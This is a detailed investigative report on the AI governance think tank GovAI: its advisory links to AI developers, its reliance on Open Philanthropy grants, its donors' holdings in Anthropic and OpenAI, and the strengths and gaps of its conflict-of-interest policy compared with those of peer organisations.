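Developers' staff can influence a paper without becoming authors. *Frontier AI Regulation* acknowledges at least five more people whom other papers list as developers' employees: Dafoe and Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind, Sastry and Richard Ngo of OpenAI, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Experts at AI companies also answered GovAI's 2023 survey on safety practices.

GovAI in turn helps developers with documents that do not carry its name. It gave some of them feedback on safety frameworks in 2024 and continued this work in 2025. GovAI reported that it received a growing number of requests for expert input in 2025, including from AI companies writing safety and security policies. It hoped to improve its advice to companies considerably in 2026.

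Neither report names a company that GovAI advised or gives the terms, such as whether GovAI's staff saw unpublished drafts, whether they promised to keep them confidential, or whether a company could comment on GovAI's related research before publication. Without the drafts, outsiders can't tell what GovAI recommended or whether the companies followed the advice. If a developer thanks its outside reviewers by name, readers learn who advised it but not which suggestions it rejected.

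The reports also don't specify whether the companies paid for the advice. Their finance sections mention only donations, which suggests that the advice was free, but these sections are brief summaries of the accounts and may omit fees. US charities must file a public tax return that separates donations from income for services, so GovAI's returns should show whether it earned fees, though probably not from whom.

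Some of the people who advised companies probably also wrote about them. GovAI had only 11 researchers at the start of 2025, and few of them specialised in safety frameworks. Jide Alaga, Freund and Anderljung wrote the 2024 rubric for grading the frameworks, and very likely at least one of them gave some of the feedback.

In 2024 Anderljung also became a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice, which describes how companies can meet their legal duties for the most capable general-purpose models. GovAI was therefore advising companies on their safety policies while one of its leaders helped write the European standard for such policies. Someone who does both can make the standard more practical, but may also help write the standard used to judge his own advice. The annual reports mention both activities, but not whether Anderljung helped advise companies or recused himself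 from that work.

GovAI and the UK AI Security Institute held a conference on safety frameworks in November 2024. According to GovAI, 100 people attended from universities, civil society and the companies that had signed the Seoul commitments, and speakers presented 51 papers. GovAI does not say how many of the 100 worked for developers.

Other events were closed. In February 2025, GovAI held a reception in Paris about the role of third parties in safety frameworks. It described the guests as experts from academia and research organisations but did not name them. The event followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. If someone with a tie to a developer had argued against outside audits there, a guest could have repeated the argument to a minister but would not have been allowed to tell her where it came from.

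## How much does GovAI depend on Open Philanthropy, and do its funders have stakes in developers?

GovAI refuses donations from for-profit organisations, so any link between its funding and AI developers runs through the people and foundations that donate to it. The largest of these donors, Open Philanthropy, awarded GovAI at least $12.7 million between May 2023 and June 2025, equal to 58% of what GovAI spent from 2023 to 2025. Some of the people behind Open Philanthropy and GovAI's smaller donors have owned shares in Anthropic or sat on the board of Anthropic or OpenAI.

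### What Open Philanthropy gave

Open Philanthropy looks for causes worth funding and recommends grants, most of which Good Ventures pays for. Good Ventures is the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, Open Philanthropy has directed more than $4 billion in grants since 2014. When it became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, it moved from serving mainly this couple to running 13 funds that other donors can join.

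| Date | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $450,000 | General support |
| December 2021 | $2,537,600 | Field-building, over two years |
| September 2022 | $50,532 | A workshop on computing power |
| Undated | $19,200 | A research assistant |
| May 2023 | $3,000,000 | General support |
| October 2024 | $2,500,000 | General support |
| November 2024 | $600,000 | General support |
| November 2024 | $400,000 | General support, over two years |
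| February 2025 | $2,995,207 | General support, in two grants |
| February 2025 | $441,613 | Field-building |
| May 2025 | Unknown | Unknown |
| June 2025 | $2,800,000 | General support |

The known sums add up to $15.8 million. Open Philanthropy's grants database lists all of them up to February 2025. The last sum comes from Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* (2025), which also mentions "May 2025 support" without giving an amount. The undated grant probably came after July 2022, because Open Philanthropy's total at that time was nearly $3 million according to the EA Forum, and the 2020 and 2021 grants alone come to $2,987,600.

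The May 2023 grant is easy to count twice because it appears in two notices with different amounts. An older notice from Open Philanthropy lists it as $1.5 million, a figure revised in March 2024, and a later one from Good Ventures lists it as $3 million, revised in July 2024. Half of the money therefore arrived, or was at least promised, more than a year after the date on the grant.

That increase fits what GovAI wrote in its report for 2023, finished around May 2024. GovAI was then close to securing a new commitment from Open Philanthropy that would cover most of its expenses for two years, "including room for growth". The July increase and the grants from October 2024 to June 2025 come to $11.2 million. GovAI spent a total of $18 million in 2024 and 2025, so the forecast was about right.

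### How much of the budget is that?

GovAI spent $3.9 million in 2023, $6.07 million in 2024 and $11.9 million in 2025, for a total of about $21.9 million. The known grants from May 2023 to June 2025 total $12.7 million, equal to 58% of that amount.

Comparing Open Philanthropy's awards with GovAI's spending year by year would be misleading. If the July 2024 increase counts towards 2024, the awards equal 38% of spending in 2023, 82% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. GovAI's dependence surely did not change that much in so short a time. The awards came in occasional lump sums, while salaries and rent were due every month.

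Pooling the three years smooths this out, except at the start and end of the period. Some of the money GovAI spent in 2023 must have come from the two-year grant of December 2021, and some of the money awarded in 2025 was probably for 2026. The estimate changes quite a lot depending on what one assumes about these amounts.

| Assumption | Open Philanthropy's money | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
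| Count every known grant from May 2023 to June 2025 | $12.7 million | 58% |
| Add half of the December 2021 grant | $14.0 million | 64% |
| Leave out the June 2025 grant, as if it all paid for 2026 | $9.9 million | 45% |

These figures exclude the May 2025 grant. Each $1 million of that grant would add 4.6 percentage points to the main estimate, so a $1.8 million grant would raise it from 58% to about two-thirds. Open Philanthropy may also have made grants in the second half of 2025. GovAI's report for that year thanks its largest donor under the new name, Coefficient Giving, but this is little evidence of later grants because GovAI wrote the report after the renaming.

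GovAI drew on $4.2 million in donations in 2023, some of it promised earlier, and spent $300,000 less than that. If GovAI has been building up a reserve, part of Open Philanthropy's money is still unspent, and Open Philanthropy's share of GovAI's spending is lower than its share of awards.

So "somewhat more than half" is a fair summary, and it agrees with GovAI's own account. On its *Conflict of Interest* page, which dates from before it left its fiscal sponsor in 2024, GovAI says that most of its funding so far has come from Open Philanthropy. The share may have been higher in the early years. By July 2022, according to the EA Forum, the Survival and Flourishing Fund had also given GovAI more than $600,000, and Effective Altruism Funds had given it more than $170,000. Open Philanthropy had given about 80% of the total from these three funders, but its share of all GovAI's funding was lower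 if anyone else gave a significant amount.

GovAI's tax returns could narrow the range, though the public copy of an American charity's return omits donors' names. It does include a test of how broad the charity's support is. To count as a public charity in the long run, an organisation normally needs at least a third of its support to come from the public, and each private donor's gifts count towards that share only up to 2% of total support. If a charity raises $10 million over five years and one foundation gives $6 million of it, only $200,000 of the foundation's money counts as public support. The charity would pass with 42% if thousands of small donors gave the other $4 million, but would have only 10% if four people gave $1 million each, because the cap would apply to them too.

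Gifts that arrive through another public charity usually count in full, and new charities have five years before they must meet the test, so GovAI is in no immediate danger of failing it. But the published figures would show how concentrated its funding is. Private foundations' returns reveal more because they list every grant paid. If Good Ventures paid the May 2025 grant itself, its return for that year should give the missing sum.

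The British accounts are less promising because they cover only the UK subsidiary, which probably gets most of its money from its American parent. Companies House's *Company Overview for CENTRE FOR THE GOVERNANCE OF AI (15883729)* gives 7 May 2026 as the deadline for the subsidiary's first accounts.

### Who else pays?

If Open Philanthropy's known grants covered $12.7 million of GovAI's spending, about $9.1 million came from other sources, including older Open Philanthropy money and the grant of May 2025. Unless the May grant was very large, other donors must have given several million dollars.

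| Year | Donors GovAI named, besides Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Waking Up Foundation, Fickel Family Foundation, an anonymous donor, small donors |
| 2024 | Longview Philanthropy, Waking Up Foundation, Frank Batten IV, several anonymous donors |
| 2025 | Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview Philanthropy, people giving through two online platforms |

Longview advises wealthy people on where to give. The small donors of 2023 together gave a little over $100,000, or about 2% of the donations GovAI drew on that year. GovAI does not publish amounts for its larger donors, and for most of them no one else does either. Longterm Wiki's *General Support of Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI)* records one exception, a 2023 grant of $116,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, equal to 3% of GovAI's spending that year.

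In its report for 2023, GovAI said it relied on a few main funders and expected to hire a full-time fundraiser in 2024. A year later, it expected to hire one in 2025 because of the "relatively small number of donors who currently support our work". Its report for 2025 doesn't mention this plan, and none of the eleven new operations staff GovAI names there has a fundraising title. The report does include a new email address for prospective donors.

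It is hard to blame GovAI much for this. Its spending nearly doubled in 2025, so it had to raise nearly twice as much from other funders just to keep Open Philanthropy's share constant. Few foundations fund research on governing advanced AI. An organisation in this field that turns down money from companies is left with governments, universities and a small circle of philanthropists, most of whom know each other. GovAI's refusal of company money protects it from depending on companies, but makes it harder to avoid depending on a few philanthropists.

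### How a donor can matter without giving orders

There is no public evidence that Open Philanthropy has ever told GovAI what to conclude, but a donor of this size could influence its conclusions without doing so. GovAI's managers know that they will have to ask for more money, and roughly when. Open Philanthropy made awards in five different months between October 2024 and June 2025. Some of these may have been instalments of a single decision, but the next award was never far off. A director in that position might wonder how the funder will react to a paper, even if it has never complained about one.

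If Open Philanthropy had stopped giving, GovAI would probably have survived at roughly its 2023 size, with half the staff. GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, of which about 60%, or roughly $7.1 million, went on staff. Open Philanthropy's known awards that year came to $6.2 million. The cost of premises also rose, from about $0.6 million in 2024 to about $2.4 million, partly because of one-off work on the new London office. Leases and 40 salaries are harder to cut at short notice than spending on workshops.

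GovAI becomes more dependent on Open Philanthropy as it grows. When Open Philanthropy pays for "room for growth", as satisfied donors do, GovAI hires people whose jobs then depend on the next grant.

A large donor also affects what other donors think. If Open Philanthropy cut its funding, smaller foundations that know its staff would want to know why. They might take the cut as a judgment of GovAI's quality, and could then end their own grants to GovAI.

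People also move between the two organisations. Luca Righetti, who set up GovAI's work on modelling threats, came from Open Philanthropy. Julian Hazell moved from research at GovAI to making grants on AI governance at Open Philanthropy. Helen Toner worked at Open Philanthropy before she joined GovAI's board, and Ajeya Cotra sat on the board while working at Open Philanthropy. No current GovAI director is an employee of Open Philanthropy, but at least one, Toner, works mainly for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to found in 2019.

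Such people have read the same papers and worked with the same colleagues, so they tend to agree about what is important without having to pass on anyone's wishes. A proposal that would seem odd to an outsider may seem obvious to all of them, and vice versa.

Yet the agreement may well have come before the money. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's AI governance grantmaking, explained its thinking in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*. His goal was to improve the outcome of "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. He cited GovAI as an example of two kinds of grant, those that pay for research into which nearer-term goals would help, and those for finding and supporting able people who want the benefits of such AI to be broad and lasting.

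GovAI already believed most of this. In 2016 its founders bet that advanced AI would be important, when few others did. A donor who funds an organisation that already shares his views has not paid it to adopt them, but he has changed which views have a staff of 40 and an office near the ministries. An equally able group that thought the main problem with AI was, say, the companies' market power would have had to find a different donor and might have stayed small. This influence comes from choosing whom to fund, so it would remain even if everyone at GovAI wrote exactly what they thought.

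### Why general support leaves more freedom

About 81% of Open Philanthropy's known funding for GovAI is labelled general support, which a grantee may spend as it chooses. Another 19% is for field-building, which means training people and helping the field grow, and less than half a percent is for specific projects.

Longterm Wiki's *Centre for the Governance of AI — Compute Strategy Workshop* covers one of the small grants, $50,532 for a workshop on computing power in September 2022. The donor approves the subject of a grant like that in advance, and the grantee cannot switch halfway through to a subject it finds more urgent. General support, by contrast, can pay a researcher to spend four months on a question the donor never thought of or would rather not see raised. By the time the donor sees a paper it dislikes, the money has already been spent.

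The donor's influence through general support is therefore slower and vaguer. It judges the organisation as a whole when the time comes to renew, and one awkward paper among 28 in a year is unlikely to decide that. But while general support leaves a think tank free to choose its topics, it also covers running costs, which gives the think tank a reason to fear losing the donor. A think tank that loses a project grant drops the project, whereas one that loses its general support has to lay people off.

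The grants' labels are only a loose guide to how the money is used. The $450,000 that Open Philanthropy gave in 2020 was for general support, but GovAI intended to use it to host two senior researchers and a postdoc. In Good Ventures' *GovAI — AI Governance Field-building (February 2025)* (2025), the field-building money has the same stated use as the general support of June 2025: research on AI governance and a pipeline of people entering the field. GovAI may treat the two much the same in practice.

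The 2020 grant is also the only one with a published account of who set the amount. The Committee for Effective Altruism Support reviewed the proposal, and its members' combined judgements determined the amount. GovAI's staff read the grant notice before it went online. Later notices are two or three sentences long and don't explain how Open Philanthropy chose the amount.

### From the donors to the developers

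The same donors have several links to AI developers.

| Donor to GovAI | Link to a developer | When |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $30 million grant to OpenAI, with a board seat for Holden Karnofsky | 2017 to 2021 |
| Open Philanthropy | Luke Muehlhauser on Anthropic's board | Until 2024 |
| Good Ventures | Dustin Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic | From 2021 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn's investment in DeepMind | Until 2014 |
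| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn's investment in Anthropic | From 2021 |
| Center for Emerging Risk Research | Its own investment in Anthropic | From 2021 |

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced that it would give OpenAI $10 million a year for three years. The $30 million total is nearly twice all its known grants to GovAI. Open Philanthropy got no shares, because OpenAI was then a pure non-profit, but it did gain influence, which was the purpose of the grant. It expected to gain more from the partnership than from what OpenAI did with the money, and Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board.

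According to the notice of that grant, two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The short notices of GovAI's grants from 2023 to 2025 contain no similar disclosures, although Cotra was on GovAI's advisory board when Open Philanthropy awarded the first of those grants.

Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, and only the $450,000 from 2020 in the table of grants clearly dates from his time there. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI is a weak explanation for anything GovAI has written since it left Oxford, because the grant belongs to an earlier period and gave Open Philanthropy no financial reason to want OpenAI to do well.

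Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI and founded Anthropic with several colleagues in 2021. That May, it raised $124 million in its first large funding round, led by Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped build Skype. Anthropic's announcement also named Moskovitz and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss charity now called Polaris Ventures, as investors.

GovAI named five main institutional funders on its conflict of interest page: Open Philanthropy, the Waking Up Foundation, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Three of the five received money from people or bodies that took part in that one round. In 2021 few rich people worried about advanced AI, and those who did gave to the few institutes that studied it and invested in the one new company that promised to build it carefully, so the overlap isn't evidence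 of a plan. But it matters to an official who thinks of GovAI's funders as five separate sources.

Moskovitz's shares matter most because his foundation gives the most. He and Tuna reportedly moved about $500 million worth of Anthropic shares into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025. If that was their whole holding, they no longer gain personally when Anthropic does well. The vehicle still benefits, because it can give away more when the shares rise. So does the Center for Emerging Risk Research, which held its shares as a charity from the start. A grantee of either would then have a slight interest of its own in Anthropic's success, as a university has in the companies its endowment owns. Moskovitz also made his fortune at Facebook, now Meta, which builds AI models too.

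Karnofsky's tie was through Daniela Amodei, who was his wife by the time she became Anthropic's president. Anne le Roux moved from GovAI to become Amodei's chief of staff. In 2023 blog essays, Karnofsky disclosed that his wife owned significant equity in Anthropic and OpenAI, and warned that this might affect his views. He left Open Philanthropy in 2024 and joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on safety.

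The link closest to GovAI's grants is less well known. *Vox* reported in July 2023 that Muehlhauser, the lead grantmaker in GovAI's field, was also one of Anthropic's four directors. A director has to look after the company, and few people were better placed to know which think tanks were writing about how governments should regulate it. Muehlhauser left Anthropic's board in 2024. It is not public whether he stepped aside from any decision about GovAI in those years.

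All these ties were in place when Open Philanthropy made its May 2023 grant, the largest entry in the table. By October 2024, Karnofsky had left and Muehlhauser was no longer on Anthropic's board. About 62% of the known money came after that. This timing is another reason to look most closely at GovAI's work from 2021 to 2024, when Dafoe held both roles.

Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind and one of its directors, but his stake ended when Google bought the company in 2014. He has been the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and he still held his investment in Anthropic when the fund granted GovAI $116,000. That sum is too small to give him much influence over GovAI. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organised the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, so he is a poor example of an investor who wants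 to keep regulators away.

### What would a shareholder want?

A donor who owns Anthropic shares might want GovAI to go easy on developers. Outside audits cost developers money, and delaying a release costs them more. If a rule delays every developer's next model by three months, anyone who owns part of a developer becomes slightly poorer.

But the same shareholder could also profit from strict rules. Suppose a licence for frontier models required a safety framework, a team of testers and expensive security. Anthropic already has all of these and a new competitor does not, so the licence might raise the value of Anthropic's shares even though it looked like a burden on the company. A donor who wanted to profit from GovAI's work might therefore prefer a paper calling for licences to one opposing them, but a donor who sincerely thought AI was dangerous would prefer it too, whether or not he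 owned shares.

This makes it very difficult to infer a motive from what GovAI recommends. A donor might favor strict proposals out of concern for safety or to protect an incumbent, and lenient ones to encourage innovation or to save a company money. The sums involved don't establish a motive either. Moskovitz and Tuna have been giving their fortune away for over a decade, and spending millions on a think tank in the hope of moving a share price they had arranged not to benefit from would be a strange way to get richer. As far as is publicly known, they had made no such arrangement before 2025, but the strategy would have been almost as strange then.

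A more believable worry is that funders trust the developers. People who have put their own money into a company, married into it, or sat on its board usually think well of those who run it. They may find it natural for safety work to be done in partnership with developers, and may see someone who wants to break up or stop the companies as not quite serious. That attitude could shape which institutes get grants even if nobody thinks about the value of their shares.

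### Has Anthropic's own money reached GovAI?

Funders' stakes in developers will matter more in future. In January 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, that staff had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, and that the company had promised to match those gifts. If even a small part of this money goes to AI governance, it could exceed everything Open Philanthropy has given GovAI. Coefficient Giving's new funds also now accept money from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna, so a grant that GovAI records as coming from Coefficient Giving might in future come partly from shareholders in a developer.

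GovAI would be an obvious choice for an Anthropic employee who wanted to support the field. It has trained some of Anthropic's staff, and two former GovAI managers have worked at the company.

GovAI names no Anthropic employee among its donors for 2023, 2024 or 2025, but some may have given, because it also thanked one anonymous donor in 2023 and several in 2024. In 2025 it received gifts from "many donors" through the charity donation websites Giving What We Can and Every.org, without naming them or saying whether any worked for a developer. GovAI's policy against taking money from for-profit organisations would not obviously cover gifts from a developer's employees, since an engineer who gives away her own shares is a private donor, though the matching payment would come from Anthropic itself.

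## What rules did GovAI adopt, and how strong are they?

GovAI wrote a short conflict-of-interest policy after it left Oxford in 2021. People with a moderate or strong conflict are supposed to recuse themselves from decisions, and GovAI takes no donations from companies. These rules dealt with the most obvious danger, that Allan Dafoe would help decide what GovAI wrote about his employer. Almost everything else depends on GovAI's judgement, and outsiders can't check how GovAI has exercised it.

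### The exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum

GovAI developed the policy partly in public. When it announced on the forum in 2021 that Dafoe would co-lead it while working at DeepMind, a commenter called ofer asked whether GovAI would keep studying how states should regulate AI companies. DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and regulation can affect Alphabet's share price. The commenter thought Dafoe's two roles created a severe conflict of interest over anything GovAI did, or avoided doing, about regulation.

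Markus Anderljung, who was helping to set up the non-profit, replied that GovAI would keep working on regulation. He described its policy work so far as cautious, since it had rarely taken a side on whether there should be more or less regulation. But he wrote that more of the research had recently become concrete enough to use in advising policymakers, so GovAI's past caution was a weaker guide to what it would do next.

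GovAI had not yet settled its rules, and Anderljung asked for suggestions. He expected that no one group from industry, policy or academia would have a majority on the board. He also expected anyone with a clear conflict of interest over a piece of research to recuse themselves, and gave the example of a ranking of AI labs by how responsible they were.

The advisory board that GovAI then appointed met the first of these aims if members are classed by their main jobs. Dafoe worked in industry and McCauley was a technology entrepreneur, while the other three worked in philanthropy, academia and a think tank. But a limit based on main jobs does not cover second roles, such as Toner's and McCauley's seats on OpenAI's board.

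After the relaunch, Anderljung posted a link to the written policy and asked ofer in particular for comments. ofer replied "This is great!" and urged GovAI to commit to staying open about its funders. GovAI had written that it did not "currently" accept funding from private companies, and ofer proposed ruling it out for the future too. An institute that might later ask a company such as Google for a grant has a reason to avoid criticizing it now.

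GovAI later changed "private companies" to "for-profit organisations" but kept the word "currently". The change resolved another of ofer's questions, which was whether the rule also applied to companies listed on a stock exchange.

GovAI also did not adopt ofer's idea of accepting money from outside effective altruism only if every board member agreed. The rule would have given each board member a veto over a gift from, say, Microsoft. It would also have exempted Open Philanthropy, whose main backer had invested in Anthropic. By 2021 companies and the movement's own donors were no longer so separate, though ofer seems to have seen the companies as the danger and the donors as safe.

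In January 2022, ofer retracted the claim that Alphabet is legally obliged to try to maximise its share price, calling it "somewhere between inaccurate and wrong". The main objection did not depend on that claim, because Dafoe had a salary and a manager at DeepMind regardless of what Alphabet's directors owed their shareholders.

### What each clause does

Under the policy, GovAI's director, Ben Garfinkel, has the final say on all important decisions except those that belong to a board. While Effective Ventures was the fiscal sponsor, its trustees had authority over GovAI. The advisory board, which Dafoe chaired, could only make recommendations, though GovAI promised to follow them.

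This kept Dafoe from approving or blocking a paper on his own. But the policy gives no procedure for handling the director's own conflicts of interest, such as when a paper criticises GovAI's largest donor. The advisory board was the natural body to judge those conflicts, but its chair had the clearest conflict of interest in the organisation.

GovAI's recusal clause covers affiliates as well as staff. It asks anyone with a moderate conflict of interest to stay out of the decision, and anyone with a strong conflict to also withhold opinions and other input that could plausibly bias the result. This second requirement is the best part of the policy, because someone who only sits out the vote can still influence it by arguing their case beforehand.

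GovAI did not define a "moderate" or "strong" conflict of interest. Suppose a researcher still owns $20,000 of OpenAI shares from an old job, and GovAI is deciding whether to recommend licences for frontier models. A strong conflict would bar her from both the discussion and the decision, a moderate one only from the decision, and a weak one from neither. The policy does not specify who judges how strong her conflict is, and it does not require her to disclose the shares.

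The clause on company donations is easier to check, because a donor's legal form is usually public record. It bars Google or OpenAI from donating money for a study. It does not mention fees, and a company that pays for a report is a customer rather than a donor. It is also unclear whether free computing or early access to a model would count as a donation. GovAI could drop the rule without breaking a promise, because it has described only what it does "currently".

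GovAI also refuses donations that it believes might compromise its independence or accuracy. That should exclude a donor who demands to approve drafts. In subtler cases, as ofer pointed out, the people judging whether a gift is harmful would be the ones tempted by the money. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Funders*, a page for one of the school's research labs, includes a very similar promise and also lists support from Microsoft Research and cloud credits from Amazon's computing business. The lab may be right that this support does no harm, but a reader who saw only the promise could not tell that companies were contributing.

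The first version of GovAI's policy listed only philanthropic organisations as funders. Since the relaunch, GovAI has added individual donors to that list but set no rule for them, so even a very large gift from a founder of Anthropic would be left to its own judgement.

| Situation | What the policy requires |
|---|---|
| A researcher owns shares in a developer | Recusal if the conflict is at least moderate, but no stated duty to declare the shares |
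| A researcher hopes to work at a developer | The same, with no stated duty to report job talks |
| Staff advise a developer without pay | Nothing specific |
| A co-author works for a developer | Nothing, unless the co-author is also GovAI staff or an affiliate |
| Someone made rich by an AI company gives money | GovAI's own judgement of whether the gift could compromise its work |
| Someone recuses themselves | No public record |

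The gap in the rules on future jobs matters more at GovAI than it would at a university with permanent posts, because many of GovAI's research fellows will soon need another job. According to its *Research Fellow* advert, they get two-year contracts that GovAI may renew, and their work may include "strategic advising".

The advert sets no limits on owning AI shares or on joining a developer afterwards. That is weak evidence that GovAI has none, since employers usually put such terms in a contract or staff handbook. A complete ban on later jobs at developers would probably be a mistake because it would put off good candidates. GovAI pays Research Fellows in London about £84,000 to £103,500, much less than developers can offer. A lighter rule would require researchers to tell their managers when they start discussing a job with a developer, and to stop grading that company until the talks end.

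### How the rules would apply to a ranking

Anderljung's example of a ranking is a good test of the policy. In 2023, a GovAI researcher could have proposed ranking five developers by their safety practices while the chair of the advisory board worked at one of them, Google DeepMind.

Garfinkel would decide whether to go ahead. Dafoe's conflict would be strong by any sensible definition, so he would not vote or offer an opinion. The policy works as intended in a case like this, and it is stricter than a rule that covered only voting.

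The researcher would then have to choose criteria and weights. Suppose one developer scores 8 out of 10 for publishing its test results and 5 for protecting its models from theft, and another scores 5 and 8. The first wins by 6.8 to 6.2 if publishing counts for 60% of the total, but loses by the same margin if it counts for 40%. No weight is obviously correct, so a small, sincere preference could decide the order.

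The people who could best advise her on the weights worked at the developers, and some of them were GovAI affiliates. An adviser from Google DeepMind has a reason to favour the practices that company is good at, and one from OpenAI has a reason to mark Google DeepMind down. GovAI would lose the advice of its best-informed contacts if it applied the policy strictly, but applying it loosely would let the companies help assess themselves. It would be better to send every developer the same questions and publish the answers, but the policy doesn't require this.

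Suppose the draft then ranked Google DeepMind fourth out of five. Garfinkel would have to approve a result that embarrassed Dafoe, GovAI's founder, who still chaired the board whose advice Garfinkel had promised to follow. Recusal would remove Dafoe's vote and arguments, but Garfinkel would still know that the result might offend him.

The policy would have helped least if the researcher had expected all this and proposed a different project, because there would have been no decision for anyone to recuse themselves from. This was ofer's point about what GovAI avoided doing.

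In 2024, the year Dafoe left the board, GovAI researchers published a rubric for grading developers' safety frameworks. GovAI described the rubric in its annual report but did not say whether anyone had recused themselves from the work. Perhaps nobody needed to, since the researchers did not grade any company. But the choice of criteria can still favour one company over another.

### Has GovAI replaced the policy?

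GovAI does not appear to have published a new version of the policy. At the end of May 2026, the one on its website still listed Effective Ventures as its fiscal sponsor and Dafoe as chair of the advisory board, though both arrangements had ended in 2024.

GovAI now has the formal board that the policy promised, and none of the directors it lists mentions a post at a frontier developer. The conflict that prompted the policy has therefore ended, but the board could still appoint someone who works for one, and the public would not know which rules applied.

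In its report for 2024, GovAI wrote that it had "strengthened its governance mechanisms" when it left Effective Ventures, but did not explain how. In 2025, it completed its first audit, which covered its 2024 accounts, but auditors mainly check whether accounts are right, not whether researchers recused themselves from decisions. GovAI also hired its first general counsel, Emily Moore. The job advert, *General Counsel*, listed building governance systems and writing organisational policies among the duties but did not explicitly mention conflicts of interest.

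GovAI has updated other legal pages. Its *Privacy Policy* (2026), revised on 14 July, covers both the American charity and its British subsidiary. In late November, the foot of GovAI's website linked to the privacy and cookie policies but not to one on conflicts of interest. Privacy law gives organisations a strong reason to keep a privacy notice current, and no similar law requires a think tank to publish its recusal rules, so this looks more like neglect than concealment. It still reflects poorly on an institute that advises companies on writing and following their own safety policies.

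The board may well have adopted an internal conflict-of-interest policy. On the annual tax return that US charities of its size file, GovAI has to state whether it has a written one and whether its directors and senior staff must declare their interests every year. Charity Navigator's *Centre for the Governance of AI Inc* page gave no rating in June 2026 because the charity-rating site had not received the public data it needed. Even if GovAI has a policy, it might not cover a director whose employer appears in a research paper, because charities often write these policies to stop insiders from profiting at the charity's expense, for example by renting it an office they own.

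A new GovAI programme creates a new kind of conflict of interest. It offers one-year salaried posts, with $150,000 in seed funding from partner funders, to people who want to found AI governance organisations, including for-profit ones. GovAI cites Trajectory Labs as an example of what earlier alumni have founded. That company builds safety tests and model training environments for frontier developers. If GovAI recommended that governments require more testing, such a company could gain customers.

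According to its advert, which the jobs site Escape the City reposted, GovAI takes no equity or other stake in the organisations that come out of the programme. Under this rule, it would not profit as a shareholder from its own recommendations. The rule does not mention investments by individual staff.

### What other organisations do

Some comparable bodies have written more exact rules than GovAI, including Partnership on AI, which takes far more money from companies. This non-profit, which brings companies, charities and universities together, began with grants from Apple, Amazon, Meta, Google/DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft. According to its *Transparency and Governance* page, each member company contributes annually. The partnership's main corporate funding always counts as general support, so that no company can pay for a particular project.

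Partnership on AI's rules require half of its directors to come from companies and half from non-profits. Partnership on AI reported that in 2025 its chair was an Apple research director and a Google DeepMind employee joined the board. The directors approve the general research plan but do not decide what individual projects find or recommend.

In the hypothetical ranking example, this rule would have kept the Google DeepMind director away from the result without anyone having to judge how serious the conflict was. The directors could still have kept rankings out of the research plan. Partnership on AI is much more exposed to companies than GovAI, but outsiders can see the limits of the companies' formal power fairly precisely.

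The Nuffield Foundation, the British charity that houses the Ada Lovelace Institute, has a stronger procedure for declaring interests. Under its *Conflicts of Interest and Related Parties policy* (2026), trustees, senior managers and the boards of its centres fill in a declaration when they are appointed and must keep it up to date, with a review every year. The form also covers spouses, close relatives and business associates. If it is unclear whether an interest is a conflict, the other members decide without the person in the room.

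GovAI could easily copy most of this, and doing so would fix the biggest weakness in the recusal clause, which is that someone has to know about a conflict before the clause can apply. But GovAI would have to extend the duty to its researchers, because they choose the criteria and write the conclusions.

GovAI refuses all corporate gifts, at least for now, which is a stricter rule than some other organisations have. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, refuses only "primary funding" from governments and corporations, according to its *our funding* page. That wording leaves room for smaller corporate gifts.

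Encode, an American AI policy campaign group, goes further. It accepts no money from corporations, foreign governments or executives of frontier AI companies, according to its *Donate* page. It takes gifts from those companies' other employees, and says it has received gifts from employees at all of them. This distinction is reasonable because an executive has more power over a company and usually more to gain from its success, though an early engineer may own more shares than a recently hired executive. Encode also takes money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main funder, Jaan Tallinn, invested in Anthropic but was not one of its executives.

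A list of forbidden donors is unlikely to catch every such link, so it helps if readers can check for themselves. The research institute Epoch AI lists its donors, including individuals, on its *Our Funding* page, with dates and sums. The entries include, for example, $600,000 from Tallinn in January 2025 and $4,132,488 from Open Philanthropy in April 2024. GovAI could publish the same details without turning away any donors, except perhaps those who insist on staying anonymous.

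## What have critics said, and what was answered?

Few people have criticized GovAI by name. Apart from the forum commenter of 2021, the main critics are a Politico reporter in 2023 and a US senator in 2024. GovAI declined to comment to the reporter and issued a short statement about the senator. Far more criticism, most of it from 2025 and 2026, concerns the wider network of donors, companies and research groups that GovAI belongs to. Some of these critics think the network serves the AI companies, and others think it is trying to cripple them.

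### Advisers too close to the companies

In September 2023 Politico published Laurie Clarke's *How Silicon Valley Doomers Are Shaping Rishi Sunak's AI Plans*, an investigation of British AI policy before the government's AI safety summit that November. The article covered GovAI among other organisations, and Clarke reported that Dafoe had roles at both GovAI and Google DeepMind. Luke Kemp, a Cambridge researcher on catastrophic risks, saw the problem as one of trust. Andrea Miotti, founder of ControlAI, which campaigns for much tougher limits on developers, complained of subservience to the AI companies.

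GovAI's refusal to comment was odd, because it could have pointed to its conflict-of-interest policy, which was already online and required Dafoe to stay out of decisions about his employer. Two years earlier, GovAI had discussed the same conflict at length with a stranger on a forum. The policy would not have satisfied everyone, but mentioning it would at least have let Politico's readers know it existed.

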